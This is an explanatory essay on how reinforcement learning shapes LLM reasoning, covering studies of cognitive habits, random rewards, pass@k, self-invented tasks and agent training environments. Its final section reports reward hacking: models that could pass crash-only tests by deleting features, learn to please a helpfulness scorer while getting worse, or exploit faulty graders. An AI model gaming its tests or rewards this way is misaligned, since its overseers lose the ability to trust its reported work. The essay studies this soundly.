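In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models of similar size identical training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

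Gandhi and colleagues attributed the difference to four habits: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen did all of these more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. To test this explanation, they first trained Llama on examples of the habits written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. It did equally well when every example reached a wrong answer, so it was learning the habits rather than the solutions. Examples with meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%.

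These examples came from the same game, but general text can have a similar effect. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pre-training on maths web pages selected for the four habits, and it again matched Qwen. Liu and colleagues got a related result with their own version of Llama-3.2-3B:

| Pre-training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Extra maths text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
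| Extra maths text, then questions joined to answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The model that scored lowest before reinforcement learning scored highest after it. Its extra pre-training had prepared it to learn in a way that the first test didn't detect. The people who choose the pre-training text therefore strongly influence what "reinforcement learning alone" can achieve, even if they write no worked solutions for the later stage.

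### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If a model learns from its rewards, then replacing them with noise should stop it improving. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on the benchmark MATH-500 before training. They trained it for 300 steps with each of these rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
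| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. With the random reward, Llama and OLMo, another family of models, improved little or got worse. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than any of the models. There, the rewards that ignored correctness changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

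Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to a habit they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, the untrained Qwen model wrote a Python program, which it could not run, and then predicted the program's output. It got 61% of these answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Simply making Qwen begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered Llama's accuracy.

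The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to *clipping*, which limits how much GRPO can change a token's probability in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 or fall to 0.08. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but the limit never stops it rising, because a probability of 1 is only 11% higher. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, so over many updates the model drifts towards whatever it was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

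*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues instead that random rewards lead the model to retrieve answers it memorised in pre-training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500's problems after seeing the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also cites work that found the clipping effect too small to matter and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) likewise argues that random rewards can help even when a model hasn't seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is still open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

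A random-reward run is a useful control for an audit, whichever explanation is right. If a model improves almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the correct rewards contributed little information about the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses this control to test base models at different stages of pre-training. Early versions barely improved with any reward. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and some from a later stage reached high accuracy even with random ones.

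Shao and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, so their results may not apply to the much larger R1-Zero. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain most of R1-Zero's gain, given its olympiad score.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether trained models could solve problems their base models could not. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

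A small example shows why k matters. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average with one attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average with 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions within its reach, but can narrow the range of problems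 it can solve.

One objection is that a model can reach the right number by luck if it has enough attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly at least once, and for 24 of them it had given at least one solution with sound reasoning. The trained model had done so for 23 out of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

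A better objection is that pass@128 undervalues reliability. Someone with a maths problem and no answer key can't tell which of 128 responses is right, so raising the success rate from one attempt in 50 to nine in ten can make a useless system useful. But the base model's ability to find the solution still matters when judging a claim that the system learned from scratch.

The length of training may also matter. One of the programming models in the study had trained for 832 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities, so their conclusion applies to the methods of early 2025, not to reinforcement learning in general. Shao and colleagues also saw signs of real learning when they rewarded correct answers. Qwen's use of code rose at first, then fell as it became more accurate without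 code.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Under GRPO's formula, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails in all 16 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its chance of success to one in 16, it can start to learn from the hard problem, which is one way a curriculum could take it beyond its base. The person who put the problems in that order would then deserve some of the credit, as would the people who started the simulated robots and games close to their goals.

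### Tasks that the model writes for itself

R1-Zero still needed tens of thousands of problems that people had collected. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove these too. In their system, the same language model invents programming tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out whichever part is missing. If the program doubles a number and the input is 4, for instance, the model might have to

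- predict the output, 8;
- find an input that gives 8;
- write the program, given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs.

The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For inventing a task, it receives 1 minus its own average success rate on that task, or 0 if it always or never succeeds. Inventing a task that it solves in one attempt out of eight gives it a reward of 0.875, compared with 0.125 for a task it solves in seven out of eight. Zhao and colleagues say they want tasks of moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest rewards for tasks the model rarely solves.

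The abstract says the system trained "without relying on any external data". It did invent its own practice tasks, but much of the design came from elsewhere:

| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Programs, inputs, descriptions and attempted solutions | The model |
| Correct outputs | Python, which ran the programs |
| The three kinds of task and the prompts that ask for them | The researchers |
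| Rules for a valid task: it runs without errors, avoids certain software packages and gives the same output twice | The researchers |
| Rewards for inventing and solving tasks, and penalties for bad formatting | The researchers |
| The first example, a program that returns its input unchanged | The researchers, who say the model could have started without it |
| Starting weights | A base model trained on human text and code |

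Python determines the result of every attempt here, much as the rules of Go do in AlphaGo Zero. But this model could already write programs, while AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and had to learn what a good move looked like.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a base model specialised in programming, the system raised the average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best earlier "zero" model of its size, which was trained on 57,000 human-made problems but started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao and colleagues' method also started from the ordinary model, it reached about 46.8, below the earlier model's 48.6. Coming that close without any human-made problems is still impressive, but the record also depended on the choice of base model.

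The method improved Llama3.1-8B by only 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human-made maths problems improved it by 4.5. Since Qwen models can also improve with random rewards, a fair test would be to train the same Qwen model on the same invented tasks with random rewards. Any advantage over that run would be better evidence that the model had learned from solving its own tasks.

### Environments built for language model agents

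Many language models now work as agents that edit files and use other software, so developers build environments for them to practise in. In each of DeepSeek's 8,000 bug-fixing problems, for example, the model gets a description of a real bug, the faulty code and a set of tests, at least some of which the code fails. The model has to change the code until it passes the tests. Someone chose which bugs to include, and the tests determine what counts as a repair. If the tests check only that a program no longer crashes, a model can earn the reward by deleting the feature that caused the crash.

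DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated possible tests for 7,655 programming contest problems. The team still had to filter the tests, using known correct solutions to remove faulty ones and keeping those that caught mistakes in known wrong solutions.

Tasks without a clear right answer are harder to grade. When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it used a neural network to score how helpful the responses were. In one experiment the scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, because it was learning to write responses that scored well, whether or not they were helpful. DeepSeek therefore used these scores as rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training.

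Whether a model exploits a faulty grader also depends on what it could do before reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't exploit a fault if it never produces the kind of response that triggers it. In one study it reviews, Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to cheat even after researchers had primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did. A grader that seems reliable with one base model may therefore fail with another, so developers need to retest it whenever they change the model.
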